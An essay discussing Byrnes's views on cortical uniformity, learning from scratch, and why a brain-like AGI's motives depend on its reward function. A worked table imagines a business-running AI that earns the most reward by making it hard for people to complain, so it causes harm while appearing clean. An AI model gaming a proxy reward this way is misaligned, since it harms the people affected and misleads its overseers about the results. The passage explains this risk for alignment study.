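Byrnes writes in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* that nothing in his discussion of timelines depends on uniformity. That is true of his modest claim that nobody can rule out scientists understanding the brain's learning algorithms well enough within 20 years. He argues that learning algorithms are much simpler than what they learn. Evolution could not have prepared the brain for quantum mechanics, so the algorithms have to rely on very general patterns, such as things being made of other things. A few different algorithms could all be this simple.

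But he also says that uniformity would greatly limit the difficulty of the task, and the much stronger claims in *Foom & Doom 1* rely on it. For readers who reject uniformity, he argues there that the algorithm of the whole brain still has to fit into a fairly small genome. This is a reason to doubt that the brain's design is hopelessly complicated. It doesn't show that the design has a single core that someone could find all at once, because a small genome has room for ten algorithms.

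### Goals for a system whose concepts have no labels

The programmers of a brain-like AGI might want it to care about finding a cure for Alzheimer's disease. If it learns from scratch, its concept of the disease will be a pattern somewhere in a vast set of learned connections, and that pattern won't exist early in training, so the programmers can't refer to it in their code. The genome can't refer to a learned concept like "scientist" either, and Byrnes's guess is that Thought Assessors evolved to solve this problem.

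The programmers *can* write the reward function, which calculates the reward from things the system can measure. Suppose an AI that runs a business compares three plans. Changing the reward function wouldn't change the results its learned model predicts for each plan, but it could change which plan the AI chooses.

| Plan | Profit | People harmed | Complaints | Profit only | Profit − 5 × harmed | Profit − 5 × complaints |
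|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | **8** | 8 |
| Careless | 10 | 2 | 2 | **10** | 0 | 0 |
| Careless, and makes it hard to complain | 9 | 2 | 0 | 9 | −1 | **9** |

The programmers want the careful plan, but "harm" is a learned concept without a label. If they use complaints as a substitute for harm, the AI gets the most reward by suppressing complaints. A better learning algorithm would not solve this problem, and could make it worse by finding more ways to get the reward without doing what the programmers intended.

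For this reason, Byrnes thinks an AGI's motives depend mainly on its reward function. His example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board and video games by planning with a learned model. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever. Animals also seem to have innate sources of social motives, since researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that drive parenting, sociability and aggression. Byrnes thinks the same is true of people's sense of friendship and justice, though the rodent evidence doesn't show this.

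Byrnes supports research on inspecting the learned concepts and labelling them afterwards, but doubts that it would be enough, because there would be millions of concepts, some hard to describe, and they would keep changing as the system learned. A company that stopped to check them all might lose to a less careful rival.

None of this requires a uniform cortex. A system with ten learning algorithms would still have unlabelled concepts if it learned from scratch, and its programmers would still have to choose a reward function. The problem would change if the cortex contained innate concepts of people, or of what helps and harms them, as some nativists believe. Engineers could then write code that refers to those concepts, but only if they could identify and copy them.

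The learning algorithm and the type of training matter more for safety than uniformity does. Byrnes accepts that language models can often follow instructions in a common-sense way, and attributes this to imitation of human text. He expects a brain-like AGI to lack that advantage because it would learn mainly by pursuing rewards. If language models turn out to be enough for AGI, as Marblestone acknowledges, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. But developers already train language models with rewards too, and the more they rely on this, the more the problem in the table also applies to transformers.

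Marblestone hopes that studying the steering subsystem will show how evolution led people to care about each other. Scientists could compare species with different social instincts, for example, to see which innate signals produce friendliness. He cautions that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence.
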